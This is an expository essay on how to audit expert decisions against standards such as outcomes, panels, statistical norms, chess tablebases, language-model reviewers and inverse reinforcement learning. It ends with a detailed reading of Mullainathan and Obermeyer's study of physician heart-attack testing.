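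A panel can also be wrong because it lacks information the expert had. Suppose a woman's record mentions only nausea, but her doctor orders a heart test because she looks grey and is sweating. A panel that reads only the record calls the test unnecessary. Its members have the record (x) but not what the doctor saw (z), and adding more members would not fix that. The auditor can avoid this problem by having the reviewers examine the patient themselves, as physicians did in a study of a language-model reviewer in Nigerian clinics.

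A panel can also see too much. If the file includes a test result that arrived after the decision, the members know something the doctor didn't and may blame the doctor for bad luck. A fair panel sees only what the expert could have known at the time.

### The statistical norm

A tool that uses the statistical norm is an imitation model used for auditing. It estimates P(a | x) as behavioural cloning does, and flags any decision whose probability is below a cut-off such as 10%. Some hospital software uses this standard to warn about unusual prescriptions, and some Chinese courts use it to warn judges whose draft sentences deviate from those in similar cases.

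Laqueur and Copus propose judging California parole decisions against the parole board's own past decisions. They would train a model on those decisions to predict the board's rulings, and use the predictions to choose cases for a second look. A decision one commissioner makes on a bad day has little effect on a model fitted to the whole board. If the model predicts a 90% chance of release and the commissioners refuse parole, for instance, someone should review the refusal as an outlier. People still make the decisions under this approach, which Laqueur and Copus call "machine-guided triage". In his doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and the Reliability of Adjudication*, Copus calls the use of such models to guide later decisions "statistical precedent".

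As in the hospital example, this standard can't reveal an error that everybody shares. If a board wrongly refused parole to nearly all elderly prisoners with a certain kind of record, the tool would pass the refusals and flag the few releases. Something like this may have happened in New York. Using later arrests as the standard, Laqueur and Copus estimated that the parole board there could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. A model of the board's decisions could not have revealed this, because refusing low-risk prisoners was normal for the board.

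Outlier flags also miss inconsistency where it is greatest. If the parole board releases half of the prisoners with a given record, the model gives each a 50% chance of release, so the tool flags neither releases nor refusals as unusual. The result might depend entirely on which commissioner heard the case. The even split might also have a good explanation, such as something the commissioners learned at the hearings. P(a | x), the probability of a decision given the record, would be the same in both cases.

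A noise audit measures how much professionals disagree when they judge the same cases. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes the method. An organisation gives several of its professionals the same set of realistic cases to judge independently. They all see the same file, so private information can't explain the differences. At one insurance company, executives expected two underwriters pricing the same risk to differ by about 10%. The median difference was 55% of the average of the two prices. For claims adjusters estimating the cost of the same claim, it was 43%.

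Real hearings seldom allow this comparison, because each case is normally heard only once. Copus's dissertation offers a method that uses the ordinary decisions of the Ninth Circuit, a United States federal appeals court, to estimate how much judges disagree.

A noise audit is easy to run because it needs no correct answer, but it measures only how much the experts' judgments differ and cannot detect a bias they share. If every underwriter charged 30% too little for the same risk, their prices would match and the audit would show no problem, even though the company was losing money.

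### A far stronger solver

Researchers have both imitated human chess players and audited their moves against near-perfect play. Game records also contain most of what the players saw, which is rare for records in medicine or law.

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) audits chess moves against a tablebase. For every position with at most six pieces on the board, a tablebase lists whether the player to move will win, draw or lose if both sides play perfectly. Programmers build it by working backwards from finished games, so its answers are exact. Anderson and colleagues decided against using a chess engine, a program that searches ahead and scores positions, because an engine may rate one move above another when both lead to the same result. They defined a blunder as a move that worsens the player's result under perfect play,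 for example by turning a win into a draw.

The study used every position with six or fewer pieces from about 200 million online games, mostly by amateurs, and about 1 million tournament games by the world's strongest players. Removing positions that were already lost, where no blunder is possible, left 24.6 million decisions from the online games and 880,000 from the tournaments. The study then tested how well the difficulty of the position, the player's skill and the time left on the clock predicted blunders.

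Their basic measure of difficulty was the share of legal moves that are blunders, which they called the blunder potential, β. Suppose a player is c times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

β / (c − (c − 1)β).

This formula roughly fitted the observed rates, with c at about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the tournament players. It gives blunder rates of 6% for the online players and 1% for the tournament players when half the legal moves are blunders, and 38% and 8% when nine in ten are.

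Difficulty predicted blunders much better than skill or time did. In a sample of online decisions, half of them blunders, a model using only features of the position classified 75% correctly. A model using only the players' ratings classified 55% correctly, and one using only the time remaining 53%. Adding ratings and time to the position features did not improve on 75%. Skill still mattered, since ratings alone gave 62% among players facing exactly the same position. In any profession, an auditor who only counts errors may be ranking experts by the difficulty of their cases, so the doctor who takes the hardest patients may look like the worst.

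McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and their colleagues studied imitation in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They built Maia, a set of nine neural networks that predict the move a human chess player will make. Each network learned from 12 million Lichess games between players in one rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. For each band, the researchers tested the networks on about 500,000 positions from other games. They left out opening moves, which many players memorise, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

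Maia's best networks predicted nearly 53% of human moves. The best version of Leela, a strong engine that learned by playing against itself, matched 46%, and the best version of Stockfish, the leading engine at the time, matched 41%. Each Maia network was most accurate for players near the level of those it had learned from. Limiting how far Stockfish looked ahead weakened it but did not make it play like a weak human, and its strongest versions predicted even weak players' moves better than its weaker versions did. Maia also predicted human blunders better than Leela did. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later model, Maia-3, matched 57.1% of moves on another set of Lichess positions, where the original Maia matched 51.6%.

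An audit that used a Maia network as its standard would pass a blunder that most players at that level make, and might flag the rare player who found the winning move. The tablebase would correctly flag the blunder and pass the winning move. Imitating better players doesn't always help, since Anderson and colleagues found some common positions in which higher-rated players blundered more often than lower-rated ones. In the examples they show, the player to move had a forced win and nothing to gain by giving it up, so the blunders were not clever gambles.

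An answer that is right for a stronger solver may be wrong for the person. Suppose two moves both lead to a draw with perfect play, but one leaves the opponent with a problem that most humans get wrong. The tablebase rates the moves as equal, although that one wins more games. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge this choice, called speculative play, but leave it out of their definition of a blunder.

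Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, measured a similar effect in a form of team chess. Each team paired a strong program with a weak Maia network, and a coin toss before every move decided which would play it. One strong program chose its moves by allowing for what the weak partners might do next. It scored 14% against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team scored 66% against Leela's team. By the engine's evaluation, its moves gave away an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning chances, compared with 1.16 for Leela's, but its weak partner gave away 3.37 points per move, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Scoring each strong player's moves by the engine would therefore have rated the better teammate lower.

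Human results also differ between positions that an engine rates as equal. Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, examined 1,661 opening positions that Stockfish scored within a tenth of a pawn of equality. After adjusting for the players' ratings, Park found that some positions favoured White and others Black, typically by about two percentage points of White's score. The pattern recurred in games from separate sets of accounts. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. Players who choose an opening may also know it well, so the study does not establish that the positions themselves cause the difference.

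One response is to use a weaker benchmark. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020) compares players' moves with those of an engine of similar strength, which is a fairer test of what a person with limited time and attention could have done. But such an engine makes mistakes of its own, so it is a less reliable standard than a solver.

### A language model as reviewer

A large language model that reviews an expert's decision mixes several of these standards. Its training text includes textbooks, published guidelines and practitioners' accounts of their work, so its verdicts partly reflect a statistical norm of what people write, which may differ from what they do. A clinic that puts its own guideline in the prompt adds a written rule. If the model then objects to a treatment plan, the objection may come from either source. For example, it might criticise a doctor in a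 small rural clinic for not ordering a scan, because the medical literature describes hospitals that have scanners, even though the clinic's guideline never mentions a scan.

Agreement with human decisions doesn't show what standard a model is auditing them against. *Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making*, a pilot study published in *Criminal Justice Policy Review* in 2026, compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offences. This comparison tests how well the models imitate human decisions. Where a model disagreed with the humans, the comparison alone couldn't show who was wrong.

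A clinic could learn more by running the same cases through the model three times: with the clinic's guideline in the prompt, without it, and with a version that changes a threshold, such as the blood pressure at which treatment should start. If the flags change with the threshold, the standard comes from the guideline. If they are the same in all three runs, the standard comes from the model's training, even if every flag cites the guideline.

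## Can the standard be inferred from what experts do?

If an auditor relies on outcomes, written rules, panels or solvers, someone has to find or write the standard. A statistical norm needs only the experts' past decisions, but an auditor who uses it will miss any mistake that most of them make. An appealing alternative is to infer from those decisions what the experts are trying to achieve, and check each decision against that goal. If a hospital's doctors mostly try to find blocked arteries without wasting tests, an auditor might be able to infer that aim from their records, and could then pick out the decisions that served it badly.

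### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Inverse reinforcement learning uses a record of an expert's situations and actions to infer a reward function r(s, a) that would explain the recorded behaviour, where s is the situation and a the action. It also requires a model of how actions change the situation and an assumption about how well the expert pursues the goal.

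Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their argument that a reward function often describes behaviour much more concisely than a list of what to do in each situation. For example, a doctor's many adjustments to a drip may all follow from the aim of keeping blood pressure within a safe range.

Unfortunately, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If the reward is zero everywhere, all behaviour is equally good, so a zero reward fits any record. Ng and Russell's remedy was to choose the reward under which the expert beats every alternative by the widest margin. Later methods more often assume that the expert is noisily rational, which means that

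P(a | s) is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α),

where Q(s, a) is the total reward the expert can expect after taking action a, and α measures how noisy the choices are.

Some ambiguity remains even if the expert behaves exactly like this and the data are unlimited. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential". To see what this means, attach any number Φ(s) to each situation and change the reward to

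r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next situation and γ, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. The expert gains Φ on entering a situation and loses it on leaving, so over a long sequence everything cancels except the value at the start, which no action can change. Both rewards therefore rank the expert's options identically. This is harmless for an audit within one hospital, but if a new treatment changes how patients progress, the two rewards may recommend different things. Records from settings that differ enough can solve that problem.

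A more serious difficulty for auditors is that inverse reinforcement learning tends to treat a consistent mistake as a goal. In the earlier hospital example, doctors tested most patients with chest pain but few with vague symptoms, even though the second group had twice the risk. Assuming that a test costs the same in both groups and that the doctors know the risks, their choices make sense only if they value finding a blockage less than half as much when the symptoms are vague. An audit against this inferred goal would therefore flag the same decisions as one against the statistical norm.

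*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a developer who only wants to imitate an expert may not need the inferred preferences to be the expert's real ones. An auditor does, because an audit uses those preferences to determine who was wrong.

### Fixing the goal and learning the errors

In Jarrett and colleagues' inverse decision modelling, the investigator states the ideal rather than inferring it, then estimates from data how the expert departs from it. The method splits the quantities that produce behaviour into a normative part, which the investigator fixes, and a descriptive part, which the investigator estimates. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which the investigator estimates the reward.

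Their main example fixes the reward and models a decision-maker with limited capacity, who maximises

expected reward − αD₁ − βD₂ − ηD₃.

Here D₁ measures how far the person's choices depart from a default, D₂ measures how far their working assumptions about the disease and the tests depart from neutral knowledge, and D₃ measures how far each new observation moves their beliefs. A large α means the person sticks to the default, a large β means their assumptions stay neutral, and a large η means they barely update on new evidence. A small positive β lets the person assume whatever makes the prospects look good, which represents optimism in the model. A negative β represents pessimism.

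In one simulation, a doctor can keep testing a patient or stop and give a diagnosis. Each test subtracts 1 point from the doctor's score, a correct diagnosis adds 10, and a wrong one subtracts 36. Each test is 70% accurate, and half the patients are ill. The chance of illness is 84% after two positive results and 93% after three. A sound doctor waits for the third positive result. An optimistic doctor, who reads too much into each result, stops after two, and so does a doctor who reads the results correctly but requires less evidence.

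Inverse reinforcement learning could not distinguish these two simulated doctors. It estimated that one acted as if the penalty for a wrong diagnosis were 27 and the other as if it were 26, when the stated penalty was 36. It therefore attributed two different errors to a single preference that neither doctor had. The model of limited capacity did distinguish them, but only because Jarrett and colleagues had fixed the penalties in advance. If those penalties are open to question, a third possible explanation for stopping early is that the doctor minds misdiagnosis less.

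Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to real decisions about when to order an MRI scan for possible dementia, using six-monthly records of 1,737 patients in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. The stated ideal subtracted 1 for each scan and added 2.5 once the clinician's belief about the patient's condition passed 90% certainty. The estimate of β was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for patients with a genetic risk factor called ApoE4, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. They conclude that clinicians were significantly less optimistic about these higher-risk groups, which they note fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

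In the slides for a later talk, *Quantitative Epistemology*, van der Schaar describes the same clinicians as "overly pessimistic" about patients at risk, but the estimates don't support that. Optimism in the model is 1/β, where zero is neutral, and it is 0.26 for all patients and below 0.002 for each of the three groups. If the stated ideal is right, clinicians came closest to it with the patients at highest risk. Differences among the three groups' β values mean little, since behaviour hardly changes once β is that high.

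Jarrett and colleagues present the method as an "investigative device" for auditing and understanding decisions. For a single patient, it can trace what the clinician appears to have believed at each visit and compare the clinician's actions with those of a perfectly rational decision-maker. In one of their examples, a patient apparently could have been diagnosed much earlier. They call these descriptions "as-if" interpretations and make no claim about what went on in a clinician's head.

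Despite its simple structure, the fitted model predicted clinicians' actions about as well as standard imitation models did. That comparison tests how well the model describes behaviour, but it can't confirm that 2.5 was the right value for certainty. The verdict that a diagnosis came late depends on that value.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's argument

Jarrett and colleagues fix part of the answer because of an impossibility result they cite from Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that behaviour has two hidden causes. One is a reward function R, which represents the person's goals. The other is a "planner" p, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. If π is the person's policy, meaning what they would do in every situation, then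 π = p(R).

The paper then shows that any reward function is compatible with any policy π. To prove this, let p be a planner that ignores the reward and always produces π. Other strange pairs of planner and reward function also fit. The person may have no goals and act purely from habit, or may have the goal of doing exactly what he or she does, and succeed perfectly. For every pair (p, R) that fits, there is also a reversed pair, in which the person wants the opposite of R and pursues it in exactly the wrong way.

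More observation doesn't help, because the argument starts from an observer who already knows π perfectly. So this problem is worse than the ambiguity about Φ, which records from different environments can reduce.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out the strange pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits can generate π in one short step, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The strange pairs reach that minimum because each can be built from π with a few extra lines of code. The reversed pair only adds two minus signs to the original, so it is about as simple.

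Finally, the pair we would consider reasonable is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and the pair would have to include that difference. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so a reasonable pair contains information about whoever is judging as well as about the person judged.

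This is the least secure step. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it but state it as a conjecture, because nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". The results about simplicity also assume a programming language with no built-in preference for one kind of explanation. But the reversed pair is a problem even without the conjecture, since simplicity doesn't distinguish a doctor who wants patients to live from a hopelessly incompetent one who wants them to die.

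People judge one another's goals and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share "normative assumptions", their term for beliefs about what people are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. On their account, we could not have learned these beliefs by observing behaviour alone.

### Two doctors

The strange pairs are easy to dismiss, but two ordinary explanations can also fit the same record. Suppose elderly patients with a certain kind of medical record have a 10% risk of a blocked artery. As before, finding a blockage is worth 50 times the cost of a test. Two doctors rarely test these patients. The mistaken doctor thinks the risk is 1%. The sparing doctor knows it is 10% but wants to protect frail patients from an invasive procedure, and counts that burden as equal to the cost of 4.5 tests. Both are noisily rational, with α = 0.25.

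| | Mistaken doctor | Sparing doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the doctor believes | 1% | 10% |
| Expected benefit of testing | 0.5 | 5 |
| Cost of testing, including any burden | 1 | 5.5 |
| Net value of testing | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Share of these patients tested | 12% | 12% |

Comparing decisions about patients at other levels of risk won't necessarily distinguish the two doctors. If the mistaken doctor underestimates every elderly patient's risk by 9 percentage points, both doctors will test 88% of the patients whose risk is 12%. Outcomes don't distinguish them either, because they can establish that the true risk is 10% but not what a doctor believed or how much weight the doctor gave to the procedure.

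Yet the two doctors need opposite verdicts if the patients want to avoid the procedure as much as the sparing doctor supposes. The mistaken doctor's untested patients should have had the test, and the sparing doctor's should not. An audit tool that has only the records must treat both doctors the same way. If it flags an untested patient with probability q, it wrongly faults the sparing doctor with probability q and misses the mistaken doctor's error with probability 1 − q. At least one of these probabilities is always a half or more. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this bound in general and shows that more data of the same kind never lowers it. The economist Ashesh Rambachan similarly shows that some mistakes cannot be tested for unless the analyst assumes limits on what the decision-maker cares about.

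### Assumptions and evidence that restore the inference

Even a loose limit on goals can help. Suppose a hospital decides, after consulting patients, that the burden of the procedure is worth at most two tests. Testing then costs at most 3, and a doctor with this record must be acting on the belief that the risk is 5% or less, when it is actually 10%. A limit on errors works the same way. If the doctor's risk estimates are never off by more than 2 percentage points, the doctor must be treating the burden as worth at least 3.5 tests. In both cases, the conclusion also depends on the assumed level of noise.

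Researchers have tried various assumptions about error. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), tried to learn the planner itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a promising first try, and say the method starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit systematic irrationality. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes errors to imperfect memory, and estimates during the task what the person has forgotten. Its stated limitations are that it assumes the person and the observer both know how the task works, and that its memory model is probably too simple for real people.

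A bias can even help an observer infer what someone wants, if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole with rewards beyond it. A rational person walks away whichever reward they prefer, so the observer learns nothing about their preference, whereas an optimist takes the risk and heads for the preferred reward. But the observer can be misled by assuming the wrong bias. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this problem as fundamentally difficult, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in psychology.

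How an expert's decisions change over time is also evidence. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who watches someone still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring that person's goals, and show that in other settings no guarantee is possible. A mistaken doctor who learned from experience would gradually test more elderly patients, while a sparing doctor would not. But a doctor who seldom tests gets little feedback, so the mistake could last for years.

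An auditor can also intervene instead of waiting. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), which concerns AI systems that learn from their users, proves that if a bias distorts actions in a fixed way, observation alone cannot distinguish a biased user from an unbiased one, even across different environments. If the bias depends on what the user currently believes, as confirmation bias does, a series of interventions that carry no reward can reveal it. The hospital could more simply show both doctors the measured 10% risk. A mistaken doctor who accepted the figure would start testing, while the sparing doctor would have no reason to change.

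The simplest intervention is to ask the doctors for their reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann make a related point with a poker player, Alice, who bets on a strong hand against a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win his money and think her hand is better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. The bet is the same either way, but the reasoning that led to it would show which she wanted. A doctor's notes might do the same if they mention frailty or record an estimate of risk.

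Relying on stated reasons also means assuming that people are honest and know why they act. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values shift with the order of the questions, and that people overlook their own biases. Using regret as evidence requires an assumption too. A doctor who says "I would have tested her if I had known the risk was 10%" is admitting a mistake by their own standard. But if the doctor regrets the decision only after hearing that the patient had a blockage, they may be judging it by its outcome, so an auditor should ask before revealing what happened.

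An auditor therefore needs something beyond the record of choices: a goal or a limit on goals, a limit on the errors experts are likely to make, or evidence about what they believed and wanted. The auditor doesn't always need an exact figure. In the example, testing an elderly patient brings an expected benefit of 5 at a cost of 1, so leaving the patient untested is right only if the procedure's burden is greater than the cost of four tests. An audit could report that threshold instead of a verdict and let doctors and patients judge whether the procedure is that bad.

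## When disagreement with a model is an error: doctors testing for heart attack

Even if the doctors, the patients and the auditor all want to find blocked arteries without wasting tests, a model's disagreement with a doctor isn't enough to show that the doctor made a mistake. An auditor who thought it was would argue that the model predicts a high risk of a blockage from the patient's record, that patients at that risk should get a test, and that the doctor therefore erred by sending the patient home without one.

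This argument needs two factual premises. The doctor must have had no relevant information that the model lacked, because otherwise the decision may be better informed than the prediction. The auditor must also know what happened to the patients the doctor did not test, or nobody has checked the model's predictions for patients like them.

In practice, the two premises tend to fail together. A model trained on test results estimates P(y | x, tested), the risk among patients with record x whom doctors chose to test. The auditor needs P(y | x, untested). These probabilities are equal if doctors choose more or less at random among patients with the same record. If doctors instead use private information z to pick out the sicker ones, tested patients have a higher risk than untested patients with identical records, so the model overestimates the risk for the untested, whose care is in question.

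### The hospital example with private information

In the first version of the hospital example, doctors tested 40 of the 400 patients with vague symptoms and found 4 of the group's 40 blockages, which is what random choice would give. Now suppose the doctors notice a sign that nobody records, such as grey skin, and their 40 tests find 30 of the 40 blockages. The chest-pain patients are the same as before.

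The 360 untested patients with vague symptoms now include 10 with a blockage, a risk of 2.8%. But a model trained on the tested patients learns from 40 people with vague symptoms, 30 of whom had a blockage, so it predicts a risk of 75%. That amounts to 270 blockages among the untested patients, when there are 10. The blockage rate among held-out tested patients with vague symptoms would also be about 75%, because doctors chose those patients for testing too.

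An auditor who trusted the prediction would flag all 360 decisions and again recommend testing all 400 patients with vague symptoms and only 120 with chest pain. In the first version, that reallocation cut missed blockages from 42 to 24. Here the doctors miss only 16, and the reallocation would raise the number to 24.

The auditor could tell the two versions apart by following up the untested patients, without knowing what the doctors had seen. If every missed blockage brought the patient back to hospital within a month, 36 of the 360 would return in the first version and 10 in the second.

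### Using outcomes to judge the suspect groups

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's study of heart-attack testing (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2022) relies on this kind of follow-up. They analysed 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked American hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. They left out people aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as metastatic cancer or dementia, who might gain little from invasive treatment.

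The definitive test for a blockage is cardiac catheterisation, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the coronary arteries, injects dye and takes X-rays. The cardiologist can open a blockage during the same procedure with a small tube called a stent. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and carries risks that include kidney failure and stroke. A stress test, which monitors the heart during exertion, is cheaper and safer but can't confirm or treat a blockage. For 2.9% of visits, patients had one or both tests within ten days. In the study, a test counts as positive if the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within those ten days, which happened after 14.6% of tested visits.

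Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict a positive test result from 16,405 variables available at the start of a visit, and held back a quarter of the patients for the analysis. They used the model only to find groups in which doctors might be making mistakes. In his slides, Obermeyer writes "algorithm ≠ arbiter of truth". To determine whether the doctors had erred, they looked at what happened to the patients in each group.

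For tested patients, the condition for error comes from comparing costs with benefits. Let c be the cost of a test, s the cost of treatment and τ the average health benefit of treating someone who tests positive, all in money. If a share Y of a group's tests are positive, ending those tests saves c per patient and gives up Y(τ − s). The group is over-tested if

Y < c / (τ − s).

The condition also requires the group's share of positive tests to be below the average for tested patients. This makes it reasonable to use τ, which comes from clinical trials, as an upper limit on how much treatment helps the group.

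Untested patients have no test results, so the second condition uses serious cardiac events in the 30 days after the visit. Let μ be the rate of such events among people without a blockage, ζ the amount an untreated blockage adds to that rate, and b* the risk of blockage above which a test is worthwhile. A group of untested patients who are fit for treatment is under-tested if its event rate m satisfies

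m > μ + ζb*.

If μ were 1%, ζ were 50 percentage points and b* were 2%, the cut-off would be 2%. Mullainathan and Obermeyer couldn't measure these quantities, so they took a cut-off from rules that emergency doctors already use, which recommend considering a test when the 30-day event rate is above 2%. They claim only that doctors accept this figure and wouldn't knowingly leave patients above it untested, not that it is ideal.

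Neither condition includes the model's prediction, so a bad model may fail to find the groups where doctors err, but it doesn't supply the evidence that doctors erred. The conditions also allow for what doctors know about risk that the model doesn't. If doctors left a group untested because they could see that the patients were safe, few of those patients would have cardiac events. The verdict applies to the group as a whole, however, and doctors may have been right about many of the people in it.

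### Tests that found little

The table divides the tested patients in the held-back data into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column covers all patients in each group's range of risk, whether or not doctors tested them.

| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per life-year saved | Share of all patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
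| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |
| All | 14.6% | $89,714 | 2.9% |

Health economists often treat $150,000 per life-year as the limit of good value. Testing costs $89,714 per life-year on average, which is within that limit, but 62% of the tests exceed it. The average is low because tests in the highest-risk group are productive enough to offset the waste in the lower-risk groups.

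The calculation assumes that a test helps only by leading to treatment. Obermeyer's slides explicitly include the assumption that simply knowing a patient isn't having a heart attack has no value. But a doctor who can rule one out may be able to send the patient home sooner or look for another cause, and the calculation omits that benefit. It also counts a test that found a blockage as negative if the cardiologist decided not to open it. Both choices would make over-testing look worse than it is, but they seem unlikely to justify tests that cost over $1 million per life-year.

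A doctor who earns money from each test may order too many while estimating every patient's risk correctly, so over-testing doesn't prove that doctors misjudge risk. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model of the decision, though, this incentive can only lead to too many tests. If doctors also leave high-risk patients untested, they must be misjudging the risk.

### High-risk patients without a test

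Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest risk group. If the model's predictions were right for untested patients, testing the high-risk ones in the held-back data would have produced 2,738 positive results, compared with the 266 that the doctors' own tests found. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered the larger number implausible and looked for what the model was missing.

The main model did not include the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, because doctors order ECGs for only some patients, about 29% in these data. For those patients, a second model added the ECG recording to the first model's prediction. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, and for every untested patient in the highest risk group.

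The fall makes sense if doctors use ECGs to choose whom to test. The first model was trained on tested patients, who had more worrying ECGs than untested patients with similar records, and it applied what it learned to everyone. In the *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021), ST elevation, an ECG pattern that suggests a heart attack, is associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of being tested and, among tested patients, a 24.7 point higher chance of a positive result. Doctors made less good use of minor abnormalities in the T wave, another part of the trace, which made a test 4.1 points more likely but had no detectable relation to its result.

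However, the second model differed from the first in other ways. It was trained on cardiac events in untested patients as well as treatment in tested ones, and its inputs included whether the patient had been tested. Some of the fall in predicted risk may therefore come from these changes rather than the ECG. Either way, the first model's predictions were far too high to serve as a standard for untested patients.

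Those patients' outcomes are better evidence. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a cardiac event if, within 30 days, a patient had a heart attack confirmed by a blood test, had a cardiac arrest or dangerous heart rhythm, or died. The blood test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had an event. Mullainathan and Obermeyer split patients into ten risk groups. In the highest, which held 0.15% of the untested patients, 15.6% had an event. In the next, which held 0.75%, the rate was 6.8%. These two groups are small, with roughly 540 visits and 45 events between them, out of about 60,000 untested visits in the held-back data.

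These rates make it hard to argue that the doctors knew the patients were safe, but they don't quite show that each event came from a blockage the doctor missed. A patient with heart disease can have a heart attack three weeks after an unrelated visit, and the count includes deaths from any cause. But the count also leaves out heart attacks treated at other hospitals, including a large one two blocks away.

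The doctors might also have recognised the risk but judged the patients too frail for an invasive procedure. That would be a legitimate reason not to test, and the measure of success doesn't account for it. Two checks count against this explanation. First, the high-risk untested patients averaged 58.5 years old, close to the 57.8 of tested patients and well below the 68.5 of patients whose records showed a reason to avoid the procedure. Second, a doctor who suspects a heart attack will order an ECG and a troponin test even for a frail patient, because the results guide drug treatment and monitoring. Yet among patients in the highest of four risk groups, 19% had neither a test for blockage nor an ECG, and 41% had neither a test for blockage nor a troponin result. The event rate was 4.3% in the untested patients without an ECG and 6.6% in those without a troponin result.

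Mullainathan and Obermeyer describe both rates as significantly above 2%. In the appendix, which splits patients into five groups, the evidence is weaker for those without an ECG. Their event rate is 4.2% with a standard error of 1.9 points, which is compatible with a true rate of 2%. The evidence is stronger for patients without a troponin test, whose rate is 6.3% with a standard error of 1.7 points. The choice of cut-off also matters, because applying the $150,000 limit to untested patients would put it at about 3.4%, not far below the rate for patients without an ECG.

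### Comparing shifts

A randomised trial would settle the matter by testing some high-risk patients at random and seeing whether they lived longer. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used time of arrival as a substitute for random assignment. Patients don't choose which shift they get, and some shifts test more than others because the triage nurses, who assess patients first, influence what the doctor notices. For example, one nurse may mention that a patient with chest pain is sweating, while another may attribute the sweating to the weather.

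For each patient, the researchers calculated the testing rate among everyone else who came in on the same shift, so that the patient's own condition would not directly affect the rate. They compared outcomes over the following year for 123,289 patients across shifts with different testing rates, using only each patient's first visit and adjusting for predicted risk, year, week, day and hour. The comparison measures the effect of testing if similar patients arrive on high- and low-testing shifts and the shift affects their later health only through testing.

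On average, arriving on a higher-testing shift had no detectable effect on patients' health. But among patients in the highest fifth of predicted risk, mortality over the next year was 2.5 percentage points lower for those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts than for those who arrived on the lowest, a reduction of 32%. This benefit did not show up in the average because so few patients are at high risk.

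The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. Age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease didn't differ detectably between high- and low-testing shifts, and predicted risk differed only slightly. The second assumption is harder to check, because an attentive triage team might also improve a patient's care in other ways. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that better overall care should have helped other patients too, but those patients did no better. However, most patients are unlikely to die within a year regardless of their care, so the benefits of better care might show up mainly among the sickest.

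The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The researchers grouped shifts with a statistical model. Doctors tested 32.3% of the highest-risk patients in the quarter of shifts with the most testing and 5.8% in the quarter with the least. If this 26.5-point difference caused the whole fall in mortality, the extra testing prevented one death for about every 11 tests. That is a large effect, given that fewer than half the tests in this risk group are positive and the researchers assume elsewhere that treatment removes only a quarter of a blockage's harm. The estimate is imprecise, so the benefit could be real but much smaller.

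The same comparison shows why paying doctors to test less might do harm. On low-testing shifts, the testing rate falls from 3.0% to 0.4% for the lowest-risk patients, which saves money, but it falls almost as steeply for the highest-risk patients. Doctors who test less seem to drop the tests they believe are least useful, but they sometimes misjudge which patients are at high risk.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer's estimates of how many more tests high-risk patients should get range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the number the hospital already runs, so the right increase is very uncertain. The low estimate comes from raising testing only in the risk group with a clear reduction in mortality, to the level of the highest-testing shifts. The high estimate comes from assuming that tests are as valuable for untested patients as for tested patients with the same predicted risk, and the ECG check gives reason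 to doubt that kind of assumption.

### Other data and other explanations

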